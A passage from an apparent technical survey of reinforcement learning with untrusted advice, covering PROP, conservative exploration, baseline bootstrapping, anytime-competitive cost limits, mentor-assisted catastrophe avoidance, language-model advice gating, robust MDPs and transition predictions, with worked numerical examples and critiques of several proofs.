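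A permanent switch would not help with the advice that predicts a cost of 1,000, because the sum never becomes positive. To handle that advice, the agent needs independent information about the baseline's cost. If the baseline were known to cost at most 1.4 per step, the agent could cap the first prediction at 140 and the next at 138.6. After one step at setting 1, the sum would be 5 + 138.6 − 140 = 3.6, and the agent would switch. Golowich and Moitra's agent clips its predictions for a similar reason, but it has to learn the limits by exploring.

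### Small errors and bad luck

PROP's consistency guarantee applies only when the error is exactly zero, which no learned function over a continuous space will achieve. Theorem 5.1 shows how the black-box rule's regret grows with ε. Li and colleagues' bound for the grey-box rule contains the radii themselves, so it does not directly show how performance declines as the error grows.

A small prediction error can sharply worsen performance. Suppose the advice correctly recommends setting 0 at every step but predicts a cost of 0.99 per step instead of 1. The temporal-difference error is then 0.01 per step. With β = 0.5, the radius shrinks steadily and reaches zero after 80 steps, after which the agent uses the baseline. Over 1,000 steps, its total cost is about 1,384, whereas following the advice throughout would have given the optimal 1,000. As the run gets longer, the ratio of the agent's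 cost to the optimal cost approaches the baseline's 1.4, as it does for any fixed percentage underestimate. If the advice had predicted 1.01 per step, the agent would have followed it to the end. The rule therefore rejects perfect recommendations when their predicted costs are one per cent too low but accepts terrible ones when their predicted costs are ten times too high.

Randomness can also make the agent reject perfect advice. Suppose the advice is exact and a coin toss, visible to the agent before it acts, adds either 0 or 2 to the cost of each step. The optimal policy then has an average cost of 2 per step, and the baseline has an average cost of 2.4. Each temporal-difference error is +1 or −1, depending on the latest toss, so the sum is a random walk. With β = 0.5, the agent uses the baseline whenever the sum is positive, which is nearly half the time in a long run. Its average cost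 is therefore close to 2.2, about 1.1 times the optimal cost.

The proof does not account for this because it uses the average of η − R, which is zero or less. A radius R larger than η gives the agent no benefit, but a smaller one causes a loss, so the negative terms in the average cannot offset the positive ones. Li and colleagues' lemma assumes that R is never larger than η, which their formula does not ensure.

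Choosing a smaller β for longer runs mostly solves this. A random walk of T steps typically ends about √T from zero, so if β shrinks faster than 1/√T, the effect on the agent's actions disappears as T grows. Consistency then approaches 1 without reaching it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable β exists but gives no method for choosing it.

Summing the absolute errors would not work either. It would detect the bad advice that predicts a cost of 1,000, since each step would add 5 to the total. But in a random environment the total would also rise steadily when the advice is exact, so the agent would eventually abandon exact advice too.

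### Experiments with a robot and car chargers

Li and colleagues tested PROP on a simulated robot that had to follow a rose-shaped curve on a plane without knowing where the curve went next. The state was the tracking error and velocity, and the action was an acceleration. The baseline was a linear quadratic regulator, and the advice came from deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method that trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate their Q-values. Training lasted up to 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, and the results are averages over five runs.

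At β = 0, PROP is the same as DDPG alone, which never converged because its exploration made the robot unstable. PROP achieved its largest average reward with β between 5 and 25. At β = 10, the average temporal-difference error also stabilized during training.

In a second test, the random disturbances pushing the robot averaged 0.5 in each coordinate for the first 700 episodes and −0.5 for the remaining 300. PROP's rewards recovered quickly after this shift. PROP worked well with β = 10 when each action coordinate could range from −100 to 100, and with β = 1 when the range was −5 to 5. Li and colleagues write that they did not fine-tune β, but the difference suggests that users would need to.

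These results are encouraging for training, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. The theorem covers a single run with given advice, whereas in these tests DDPG kept learning from data produced by PROP's own actions. Part of the gain probably came from the regulator keeping the robot in a region where the networks could learn. The tests also vary only β and leave out the black-box rule with a fixed λ, so they do not measure what the value estimates add. The shift was also mild for the baseline. Reversing the disturbances should hardly change the regulator's cost, because it ignores forecasts and treats both directions alike.

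Li and Sun used real charging records. They simulated two car chargers with solar panels over days of 144 ten-minute steps. The baseline was a predictive controller that relies on the departure times and energy needs that drivers enter, like the one in use at Caltech. DDPG trained for 800 episodes on a day in May 2019 with strong sunshine, and then for 400 episodes on a day in July 2021 with none. Li and Sun scaled the rewards so that the baseline's stayed the same. The average rewards over ten runs, where values closer to zero are better, were:

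| β | Before the shift | After the shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (learned policy alone) | −2,380 | −3,780 |
| 0.1 | −1,813 | −2,386 |
| 1 | −1,827 | −2,320 |
| 10 | −2,155 | −2,192 |
| Baseline alone | −2,153 | −2,153 |

Before the shift, the mixtures with β = 0.1 and β = 1 did better than both the learned policy and the baseline. This is more than the theory predicts, and it again suggests that the baseline helped the networks learn. After the shift, no mixture matched the baseline, but all did much better than the learned policy alone.

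Li and Sun describe β = 1 as a nearly optimal compromise. Compared with the baseline, it reduced the loss by 15 per cent before the shift and increased it by 8 per cent afterwards. On these figures, it is better than the baseline if fewer than about two-thirds of days resemble the later one. The 8 per cent increase is uncertain because the standard deviation after the shift was 419, more than twice the difference of 167. No single β was best in both periods, so the user still has to decide how much to risk on the advice, a choice that value estimates were supposed to make unnecessary.

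In both simulations, the baseline could take over at any time and undo most of the harm. Neither simulation included a state from which the baseline could not recover, and PROP's assumptions rule out such states.

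## Safety at every step and irreversible mistakes, 2016 to 2026

If there is a single state from which the baseline cannot recover, the agent again faces a strict tradeoff between consistency and robustness, even when it can see the predicted Q-values.

### A region with no way back

An agent has T steps and receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays where it is. It can also enter a new region that it can never leave, and the advice recommends entering. The reward there is 2 per step if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong.

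Suppose the agent enters at once with probability p and otherwise stays outside for good. If the advice is right, the agent earns 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p per step on average, while the optimum is 2. If the advice is wrong, it earns 1 − p, while the optimum is 1. As fractions of the optimum, where larger is better, consistency C and robustness R are

C = (1 + p)/2 and R = 1 − p, so R = 2 − 2C

Raising C from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers R from 1 to 0.5, and perfect consistency leaves no robustness at all.

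Waiting before entering does not help. The agent's rewards before it enters are the same whether the advice is right or wrong, so its entry time cannot depend on whether the advice is right. If it stays outside for an average fraction x of the run, then C = 1 − x/2 and R = x, which is the same line. If the reward in the region is G per step instead of 2, the line becomes C = 1 − (1 − 1/G)R. As G grows, C + R approaches 1, the limit that Brüstle and colleagues proved for the prophet problem.

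Policies with the same ratios can carry very different risks. An agent that enters the region at once with probability 0.1 has a robustness of 0.9, but if the advice is wrong, it earns nothing in one run in ten. An agent that always enters after 90 per cent of the run has the same robustness, and in every run it earns 90 per cent of what staying would have earned. But if the region stands for a broken robot, the second agent is worse, because it breaks the robot in every run.

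Value estimates do not help because they are the same in both cases. With n steps left, the advice predicts a total of 2n for entering and 1 + 2(n − 1) for staying one more step. While the agent stays, it receives the predicted reward of 1, so every temporal-difference error is zero. The first error appears after the agent has entered the bad region, when it can no longer act on it.

### Exploring on a budget

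The patient agent earns first and takes its risk later. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, built an algorithm on this idea. In their example, a company wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any time. The current website is a default arm with a mean reward of μ₀. After every round t, the means of the arms pulled so far must add up to at least

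(1 − α)μ₀t

where α is the fraction of revenue that the company is willing to risk. The amount by which the sum exceeds this limit is the learner's budget.

Each pull of the default arm adds αμ₀ to the budget, which is 0.05 when μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. An untested arm might give no reward, and a single pull would then use up 0.45. The learner has to pull the default arm nine times before it first tries an untested arm.

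The Conservative UCB algorithm starts each round by finding the arm that UCB would choose. It then calculates what the budget would be after pulling that arm, using the lower confidence limit of every arm except the default. If the budget would not be negative, it pulls the arm. Otherwise it pulls the default. As the confidence intervals shrink, good arms use up less of the budget and the learner can explore more freely.

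With K alternatives and n rounds, Conservative UCB's regret is at most of order √(nK) + K/(αμ₀), ignoring logarithms. A simpler method would pull only the default arm until the budget exceeds UCB's worst-case regret, but this can multiply the regret by 1/(αμ₀). For four alternatives, a million rounds and the values above, UCB's regret is of order 2,000. Conservative UCB adds about 80 to this, whereas the simpler method raises the total to about 40,000.

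Wu and colleagues also prove that no learner can avoid the added term in the worst case, even if it only has to meet the limit at the end of the run. In their simulations, however, an algorithm held only to that final limit had much lower regret because it could explore early.

The constraint applies to the arms' mean rewards, so an unlucky day can still bring in less than 90 per cent of the usual revenue. The guarantee also depends on the default arm's mean reward staying at μ₀ whatever the learner has just tried, which is true in bandits but not in MDPs.

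### When the baseline cannot rebuild the budget

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues warn in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that an action in an MDP can look safe for one step but lead to states where the agent can no longer meet its constraint. In the earlier example, the baseline earns nothing inside the bad region, so following it there does not restore the budget.

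Garcelon and colleagues define "no worse than the baseline" by the expected total reward of the sequence of policies the agent has actually used. At every time t, this must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's expected total reward, with high probability. The condition does not use actual rewards because even the optimal policy can be unlucky, so the agent cannot guarantee that its rewards will always keep up with the baseline's. Nor can the agent estimate its average over all possible runs, since it sees only one.

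The CUCRL2 algorithm keeps a set of transition models that fit the data. It computes an optimistic policy, as the standard algorithm UCRL2 does, then estimates the reward of this policy and all earlier ones under the least favourable models in the set. The agent runs the new policy if the constraint holds even on these estimates, and otherwise runs the baseline. The estimates include an allowance for the reward a policy may lose while it recovers from the state in which it took over.

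The regret grows like √T, as it does for UCRL2, but the proof assumes that every policy can eventually get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent traps. Long-lasting traps raise the bound by increasing Υ, the longest average time any policy takes to travel between two states. Suppose there are two states and two actions, α = 0.1, the baseline earns 1 per step, and escaping from the bad region takes 10,000 steps on average. The bound on the number of steps spent following the baseline then exceeds 8 trillion. The real number may be far smaller, and Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether the assumption is necessary.

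They tested CUCRL2 on a simulated warehouse with room for six items. The baseline earned 0.565 per month on average, compared with 0.603 for the optimal policy. Over the first 15,000 steps, UCRL2 often violated the constraint, while CUCRL2 never did. The tested version re-evaluated old policies using newer data, which the regret proof does not allow. A bad order in this warehouse is also easy to correct later.

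If the task restarts after a fixed number of steps, a trap lasts only until the next restart, and the number of episodes spent on the baseline grows only logarithmically. But a cumulative budget still lets the agent concentrate its losses in one episode. With α = 0.1, after nine baseline episodes worth 10 each, the agent can earn nothing in the tenth. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) prevents this by requiring that the expected reward in every episode is not much worse than the baseline's. Individual episodes can still go badly because the limit applies only to expected reward.

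In constrained MDPs, a related model, the final policy must also stay within limits, for example on energy use. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) explains that such limits can change which policy is optimal, while conservative exploration restricts only how the agent learns.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

A designer can avoid risky exploration by training the new policy on records of the baseline's past decisions. The danger then comes from actions that the records hardly cover. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) handles these actions by copying the baseline. If the data contain fewer than N examples of an action in some state, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. It gives the remaining probability to the best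 of the actions with at least N examples.

Suppose the baseline chooses actions a, b and c 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. The records contain hundreds of examples of a and b, with estimated values of 5 and 7, but only two of c, with an estimated value of 40. Ordinary training would produce a policy that always chooses c. The method of Laroche and colleagues keeps c at 20 per cent and gives b the other 80. The new policy never enters the region with no way back if the baseline never does.

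In a finite MDP with S states and A actions, the new policy's expected return is, with probability 1 − δ, at most ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) ln(2SA2^S/δ)) − the estimated improvement

and V is the largest possible return. This guarantee is very weak for realistic amounts of data. Laroche and colleagues' main test was a grid with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128. Reducing it to 0.1 would require about 33 million examples of each action that the policy changes.

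The experiments give better evidence of safety. Laroche and colleagues repeated each test on a finite problem with 100,000 random data sets and averaged the worst 1 per cent of results. Ordinary training improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even from large data sets, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. A rival method that penalises rare actions performed excellently on average but also failed badly in some runs with little data.

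A variant of baseline bootstrapping that can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it outperformed the baseline even in the worst 1 per cent on this grid. It has no proven guarantee, and its advantage disappeared when a random policy had collected the data.

Laroche and colleagues also trained a neural network for a simulated helicopter with continuous states. They replaced the count with a measure of how many similar states the data contained. With a threshold of at least 8, the policies beat the baseline even in the worst 10 per cent of runs. Ordinary deep Q-learning did worse than the baseline on average. The theorem does not cover this version, and the result depends on whether nearby states behave alike.

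### A cost limit at every round

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, set a stricter limit that must hold at every round of every episode, including the first. They separate the reward that the agent tries to maximise from a cost that it must control. In a data centre's cooling system, for example, the reward might be energy efficiency and the cost might measure overheating. A trusted policy, the prior, already keeps the cost low. At every round h, the agent must satisfy

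Jₕ ≤ (1 + λ)Jₕ† + hb

where Jₕ is its total cost so far and Jₕ† is what the prior would have paid by then under the same random events. Larger values of λ and b give the learned policy more freedom. With λ = 0.1 and b = 0, the agent's running total may never exceed the prior's by more than 10 per cent.

Comparing both policies under the same random events removes the problem of bad luck that Garcelon and colleagues described. The guarantee also needs four assumptions about how far the effects of an action can spread:

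- Every round costs at least ε, and a unit change in the state or action changes the cost by at most L_c.
- A unit change in the state or action changes the next state by at most L_f, whatever random event occurs.
- If the prior takes over from two different states, their distance after k rounds is at most p(k) times the initial distance.
- A unit change in the state changes the prior's action by at most L_π.

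The agent must know these constants, or cautious bounds on them, but it can learn the rest of the dynamics as it goes. The third assumption resembles PROP's condition on its baseline.

The agent never sees the states that the prior would have visited, so it cannot calculate Jₕ†. It does know how far each of its actions is from the prior's action in the current state. A deviation of size d adds at most L_c × d to the cost of that round and at most L_c(1 + L_π)L_f × d to the cost of the next, after which the effect changes in proportion to p(k). Over the whole rest of the episode, the deviation adds at most Γd.

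For the cart from the linear control section, with the cost function 1 + |x| and the regulator as the prior, these effects form the same sum as in the PROP example, so Γ is at most 4.

At each round, Yang and colleagues' safety procedure does the following:

1. Start with an allowance of D = λε + b.
2. Take the learned policy's action if its distance d from the prior's action satisfies Γd ≤ D. Otherwise take the nearest action that does.
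3. Subtract Γd from the allowance and add λε + b for the next round. If the costs observed so far justify a larger allowance, use that instead.

For the cart, let λ = b = 0.2 and ε = 1. The first allowance is 0.4, so the agent may move up to 0.1 away from the prior's action. The next allowance is at least 0.4 if the agent moves that far, and at least 0.8 if it follows the prior exactly. In the second case, if the first round's cost is 3, the prior's cost is also 3. The constraint permits an extra 20 per cent of this, or 0.6, so the next allowance is 1.0 and the agent may move up to 0.25.

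When the possible harm is bounded, the same procedure makes an agent wait before entering a region it cannot leave. Suppose a round costs 1 outside the region and at most 2 inside, and the prior never enters. Two runs on opposite sides of the boundary never get closer, so p(k) = 1. In an episode of 1,000 rounds with λ = 0.1 and b = 0, the agent cannot enter before round 910, when its allowance reaches 91, enough to cover the possible extra cost of that round and the remaining 90. If the cost inside is unbounded, Γ is infinite and the agent can never enter.

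The constraint applies to the running total, so it does not guarantee that each step is safe. If the cart follows its prior for 99 rounds, its allowance reaches at least 40, and at round 100 it may choose an action 10 away from the prior's. The total cost stays within its limit even if that action sends the cart into a wall. Yang and colleagues treat keeping a system out of forbidden states as a separate problem.

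### The price of the cost limit

The safety procedure works with any learned policy, even a random one. Yang and colleagues' learning algorithm, ACRL, trains the policy with the procedure in place so that the policy also earns high rewards. ACRL adds the remaining allowance and the history of costs and deviations to the state, then plans with the most favourable transition model that fits the data. The policy can therefore learn to save its allowance for the rounds where deviating from the prior helps most.

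For transition models that are linear in known features, the regret over K episodes of H rounds is at most

K × E Σₕ Lₕ[η − (λε + b + Gₕ)/Γₕ]⁺ + a term of order √(H³V²K)

leaving out logarithms. Here η is the largest distance between the prior's action and the optimal one, Lₕ is the most that the Q-value can change per unit change in the action, and Gₕ is the extra allowance from observed costs. V is an upper limit on the total reward, and the bracket counts as zero if it is negative. The second term is the cost of learning, which becomes negligible per episode as K grows. The first is the same in every episode, however much the agent learns. If the cart's optimal action is 0.5 away from the prior's and Gₕ is zero, the bracket is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

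Yang and colleagues call the first term inevitable. Some loss is inevitable if the best policy breaks the cost limit, but they do not prove that the loss must be as large as this term. The safety procedure also rejects some safe actions. For example, when the cart deviates by 0.1, the procedure deducts 0.4 from the allowance, although the deviation adds only 0.2 to the total cost.

In the main experiment, an agent decided how much computing power a data centre should use each hour. The reward favoured revenue and low carbon emissions, and the cost grew with the backlog of unfinished work. The prior was designed simply to keep the backlog small. Yang and colleagues used records of renewable power in California and of demand on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with three months of data for training and two for testing.

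An agent trained only for reward had an average cost of 2,070 and a worst cost of 5,016, compared with 28 and 35 for the prior. Standard constrained reinforcement learning kept the average cost within its limit but violated the round-by-round constraint in 27.5 per cent of cases at λ = 2 and 58.6 per cent at λ = 6. No policy that used the safety procedure violated the constraint, even a random one, although the random policy earned very little reward. ACRL earned more reward than a policy trained without the procedure and restricted only after training.

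These limits were loose, since λ = 2 already allows three times the prior's cost plus b per round. The cost also included the square of the backlog, so it meets the assumption about L_c only if the backlog is bounded.

### Asking a mentor

If a baseline always stays outside the region, the agent cannot learn from it whether entering would be a mistake, but it can learn this from a mentor who knows. Asking the mentor once, at the first step, would let the agent get the optimal return in both cases, minus the penalty for asking.

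*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent has to ask for help. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If the payoff is 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds, the average is still 0.999, but the probability of getting through all of them is only 37 per cent. At 0.9999 per round, it is 90 per cent.

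Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose every round brings a new situation with two possible actions, and a coin toss decides which one is fatal. The mentor's earlier answers don't help the agent in the next round. An agent that asks in 90 out of 100 rounds has to guess ten times, and its chance of survival is about one in a thousand.

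The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary online problem without catastrophes. Under this condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero as the run gets longer. In the simplest case, the agent knows that the mentor follows one of 1,024 policies. If it asks whenever the remaining policies prescribe different actions, each answer eliminates at least one of them. It therefore asks at most 1,023 times, even in a million rounds, and always acts as the mentor would.

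*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic rule for larger problems. The agent acts alone if the current state is close to relevant states where it has already asked for help, and otherwise it asks again. It never observes its payoffs, because in reality an agent would see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The rule is reliable only if the same action is right in nearby states, which is not true at the edge of a cliff, for example.

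In both papers the goal is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does, so the mentor serves as a trusted baseline. This protection disappears if the mentor's answers are themselves untrusted predictions.

### When to consult a language model

A language model can give advice about almost any situation, but the advice may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues point out that guaranteeing consistency or robustness with such advice requires a new model of the problem and a new proof. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) addresses part of this problem. Its agent can ask a language model for an action, at a cost, and has its own learned policy as a fallback.

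Before asking, the agent predicts the possible answers and works out what it would do after each. It asks only if the expected gain, minus a margin for error, exceeds the penalty for asking. Shihab and colleagues tested this on two tasks from BabyAI, a set of simulated grid worlds with written instructions, using language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

On one task, the selective agent's average return was about 0.03 higher than without advice. It made about 80 calls, compared with about 3,400 for an agent that asked at every step. The agent that asked at every step did worse than one that never asked, because bad advice kept overriding a policy that was improving. On the other task, selective advice had no measurable benefit. The selective agent also did no better than one that made the same number of calls on a fixed early schedule, so the gain seems to come from asking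 rarely rather than from asking at the right moments.

The error margin that the theory supports was so wide that an agent using it never asked. The successful version used a narrower margin that the theory does not support.

The agent uses a separate certificate to check the advice before acting on it. It keeps a lower and an upper limit on the Q-value of every action, and may take the advised action only if that action's lower limit is at least the highest upper limit of any action, minus a tolerance ε. Suppose the highest upper limit is 8, the advised action's lower limit is 7.2, and ε = 1. The best action is worth at most 8 and the advised one at least 7.2, so the advice is at most 0.8 worse and passes the test.

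This reasoning is valid only if the limits are correct, which Shihab and colleagues assume. An agent with no other information would have to set zero as the lower limit for entering the region with no way back. The certificate would then reject the advice to enter, even when that advice is right.

The certificate also covers only the advised actions that the agent carries out, and it limits the loss from each one separately. These losses add up, so 1,000 such actions with ε = 0.1 can lead to a total loss of 100. At all other steps the agent follows its fallback, which may be poor. Advice changes which states the fallback visits and what data it learns from, so a proof that the fallback learns well by itself no longer applies.

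Shihab and colleagues' bound on total regret is therefore conditional. It is the sum of the tolerances of the advised actions, a term for the chance that the limits are wrong, and the fallback's regret on the states that the agent actually visits. They show how to bound the fallback's regret for one type of fallback in a finite table, where it again grows with the number of states. In a test on a small chain of states, the total loss of such a fallback grew almost linearly with time when the agent also took advice, with a slope of 0.975 compared with 0.724 without advice.

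## Predicted transition models, from 2025

An agent can also receive a predicted transition model P̂ instead of predicted Q-values. P̂ is a table that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The agent can compute Q-values from P̂ and recompute them if the rewards change.

Such a model is easier to check than a Q-value, because every observed step is direct evidence about one row of the table. But small errors in the model can have large effects. Let d be the error in the worst row, which is the sum of the absolute differences between its predicted and true probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that plans as if P̂ were true can lose up to γd/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 and d = 0.001, that is 9.9 out of a possible 100. For example, a machine that earns 1 per step is worth 100 if it never breaks, but only about 95 if it breaks once in 2,000 steps on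 average, even though d between these two models is 0.001.

### Planning for the worst model

A designer who doesn't trust any single model can list all the plausible ones in an uncertainty set and choose the policy with the best worst case:

the largest, over policies π, of the smallest, over models P in the set, of R(π, P)

where R is the expected total reward. This is a robust MDP. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treats it as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent picks the transition probabilities. The problem becomes much easier if the opponent can choose the probabilities in each state independently, an assumption called rectangularity. As Abate, Badings and colleagues, in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain, the agent can then find an optimal policy efficiently by robust value iteration, which replaces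 the expected next value in the Bellman equation with the worst one that the set allows. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves for its version of the problem that the agent needs neither memory nor randomness, and that a single fixed model attains the worst case.

Robust plans tend to be over-cautious because they assume the worst case for every transition at once. Suppose a robot has to pass through 20 doors, and the data suggest that each is open with a probability between 0.9 and 1. Robust planning uses 0.9 for every door, which gives the robot a 12 per cent chance of getting through all 20. If the true probability is 0.95 for every door, the chance is 36 per cent. The robust objective also ignores performance under all models except the worst. Abate and colleagues point out that several policies can perform equally well in the worst case but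 differently under other models.

### A predicted model as advice

*Plan for the Worst With Advice*, from 2025, adds a predicted transition model to a robust MDP, which has a set of possible transition models. Consistency measures how well a policy performs if the prediction is right. Robustness measures how well it performs under the worst model in the set. The paper proposes a family of optimisation problems whose solutions are Pareto-optimal policies, so no other policy improves one measure without worsening the other. Under standard assumptions about the set, these policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. A selection algorithm then uses the max-min rule to pick the policy whose lower measure is as high as possible.

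A small example shows what such a frontier looks like. A robot crosses three areas in turn and has two actions in each. A detour always earns 6. A shortcut earns 10 if the robot gets through and nothing if it does not, and either way the robot continues to the next area. The expected rewards are:

| Area | Detour | Shortcut, worst model in the set | Shortcut, advised model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
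| A | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 7 |

To put both measures on one scale, divide the worst-case total by the best possible worst case, 18, and the total under the advised model by the best possible total there, 24. Larger is better. Of the eight deterministic policies, four are Pareto-optimal:

| Shortcuts taken | Worst-case total | Total under the advice | Robustness | Consistency |
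| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 | 18 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A | 17 | 21 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| A and B | 14 | 23 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| A, B and C | 8 | 24 | 0.44 | 1 |

Taking only shortcut B earns 15 in the worst case and 20 under the advice, so taking only A is better in both cases. One way to trace the frontier is to maximise w times the worst-case total plus (1 − w) times the total under the advice. As w falls from 1 to 0, the robot adds shortcut A at w = 0.75, B at 0.4 and C at about 0.14.

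The max-min rule selects shortcut A alone, whose weaker measure, 0.88, is higher than that of any other row. A robot that took shortcut B 28 per cent of the time and shortcut A otherwise would raise both measures to about 0.90, so randomising helps slightly in this example. The rule weights both measures equally and does not account for how likely the advice is to be right.

The user knows the worst-case total before the robot starts, however poor the advice is. But this guarantee holds only if the true model is in the uncertainty set. If the true chance of getting through area A is 0.2, below the set's minimum of 0.5, the selected policy earns 14, less than the guaranteed 17.

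### Why a predicted model cannot promise to save samples

An uncertainty set usually comes from data, which can be expensive to collect. Lyu, Jiang and Cheung (2025), in *Efficiently Solving Discounted MDPs with Predictions on Transition Matrices*, asked whether a predicted model can reduce the amount needed. Their learner knows the rewards and can draw a random next state from the true environment for any state and action. It wants a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum. With N state-action pairs, the best methods without predictions need of order

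N/((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, ignoring logarithms, and no prediction-free method can do better in the worst case. A learner that knew P̂ to be exact would need no samples at all. Golowich and Moitra could improve on prediction-free learning by assuming that the predicted Q-values never underrate the best action. Lyu and colleagues assume nothing about P̂, and they prove that the learner then cannot promise to beat the prediction-free number.

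Their proof uses machines that earn 1 per step until they break. The learner has to choose one of 1,000 machines, and γ = 0.99. According to P̂, machine 1 has a 0.30% chance of breaking at each step and the others have a 0.34% chance. If P̂ is correct, machine 1 is worth 77.1 and each of the others 74.8. But P̂ may be wrong about one of the others, whose true chance of breaking is 0.26%, which makes it worth 79.5. To be within 2 of the optimum, the learner must choose machine 1 if P̂ is correct and the mispredicted machine if it is not.

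The learner has to test the machine to distinguish the two cases. In 20,000 trials it would see about 68 breakdowns in the first case and 52 in the second, with a typical random variation of about 8. As in the earlier argument for bandits, any of the machines could be the underrated one, so the learner needs roughly that many trials of each, or 20 million in all. Checking the prediction therefore takes about as many trials as learning without it, although the wrong row has an error of only 0.0016.

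In the formal theorem, a method that succeeds with probability 1 − δ when P̂ is exact, using at most

(N/3 − 1) × ln(1/(4.1δ)) / (300(1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, must fail on some other MDP with the same P̂ and the same number of samples. For N = 3,000, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 5.3 million. With these numbers, however, the three machine values in the printed proof are 75, 75.9 and 76.9. Machine 1 is then within 1 of the best in both cases, so the proof limits how cheaply a learner can estimate values rather than choose a policy. Wider gaps, as in the example above, give a limit of the same order for policies.

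The theorem does not rule out good results from few samples. A learner that follows an exact P̂ is optimal from the start, but it can't know that P̂ is exact, so it can't safely stop sampling early.

### An algorithm that uses the model anyway

Lyu and colleagues also offer an algorithm, OpPMD, that uses P̂ without knowing its error. It treats the MDP as a game between two sets of numbers, an estimated value v for each state and a weight μ for each state-action pair, which represents how often a good policy uses it. In each round, OpPMD:

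1. samples transitions and moves v a small step in the direction that the samples suggest;
2. uses P̂ to guess how the weights should change in the next round, and moves them in that direction in advance;
3. corrects the previous guess using all the transitions sampled so far.

The step sizes shrink as the corrections add up, so a good model allows larger steps. At the end, OpPMD averages the weights over all rounds and turns the average into a policy.

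For a model whose worst row has error d, Lyu and colleagues claim that the number of samples is of the order of the largest of

S/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), N × min(1, d²)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) and N/((1 − γ)²ε)

where S is the number of states. With a bad model, this is 1/(1 − γ) times the prediction-free minimum, a factor of 100 when γ = 0.99. With a good model and many actions per state, it would be well below that minimum.

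The second half of this claim cannot be true in general. The MDPs in the impossibility proof have more than 2N/3 states, so the first term keeps the claimed bound above the minimum there. But the same machines also fit into an MDP with two states, working and broken, and one action per machine in the working state. The first term is then small when there are many machines, and the second is small because the error d is only of order (1 − γ)²ε. The learner still needs about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) trials of each machine, which for small ε is far more than the third term allows. The proof wrongly treats the old samples that OpPMD reuses as newly drawn, although the current values v depend on them.

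*Efficiently Solving Discounted MDPs via Predictions with Unknown Prediction Errors*, which appears to be a later version of this work, again reports a lower bound and an algorithm that improves on the best known bounds "in favorable cases". The two-state example shows that, without further assumptions, such a gain cannot be guaranteed for every model with an error of order (1 − γ)²ε.

Lyu and colleagues tested OpPMD on one small MDP, comparing it with an exact model, with a model whose error was above 1, and against an earlier method of the same type that uses no predictions. OpPMD with the exact model performed best, but they caution that this does not mean their algorithm is better in general. They did not test models that were only slightly wrong.

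### Forecasts of what will happen next

Even a perfect transition model gives only probabilities. A weather forecast can be more informative because it predicts the wind over the next few hours rather than describing its average behavior. *Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Transition Predictions* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies forecasts of this kind, which an agent can use to outperform the optimal policy of the ordinary MDP.

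Suppose an agent chooses between two doors at every step, and each door independently has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a reward of 1. Without a forecast, the agent earns 0.5 per step on average. If it knows in advance where each door leads, it averages 0.75, because it gets nothing only when neither door leads to a reward. In general, the average of the best outcome is at least as large as the best average outcome, a case of Jensen's inequality. The same gain can recur at every step of the Bellman equation, so Lu and colleagues call the total the Bellman–Jensen gap.

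The obvious way to use a forecast is to make it part of the state, but the number of states then explodes. With 10 states, two actions and forecasts for three steps, there are at least 10⁶⁰ possible forecasts. Lu and colleagues instead store one number per state, its average value before the forecast arrives:

V(s) = the average over forecasts of the largest, over plans for the next K steps, of (the expected reward in those steps + γᴷ × the expected V of the state reached)

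The BOLA algorithm estimates V in advance from samples of transitions and forecasts. During the run, it gets a new forecast every K steps and commits to the K actions that look best.

A successor paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lets the agent react to each new state within a block of K steps. This also makes planning easier, because finding the best fixed sequence of actions is NP-hard in the worst case, while planning with reactions takes on the order of KS²A operations per forecast, where A is the number of actions.

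The successor paper compares the agent with one that knows the entire future. If the forecasts cover all actions, the agent's loss is at most

γᴷ/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)²

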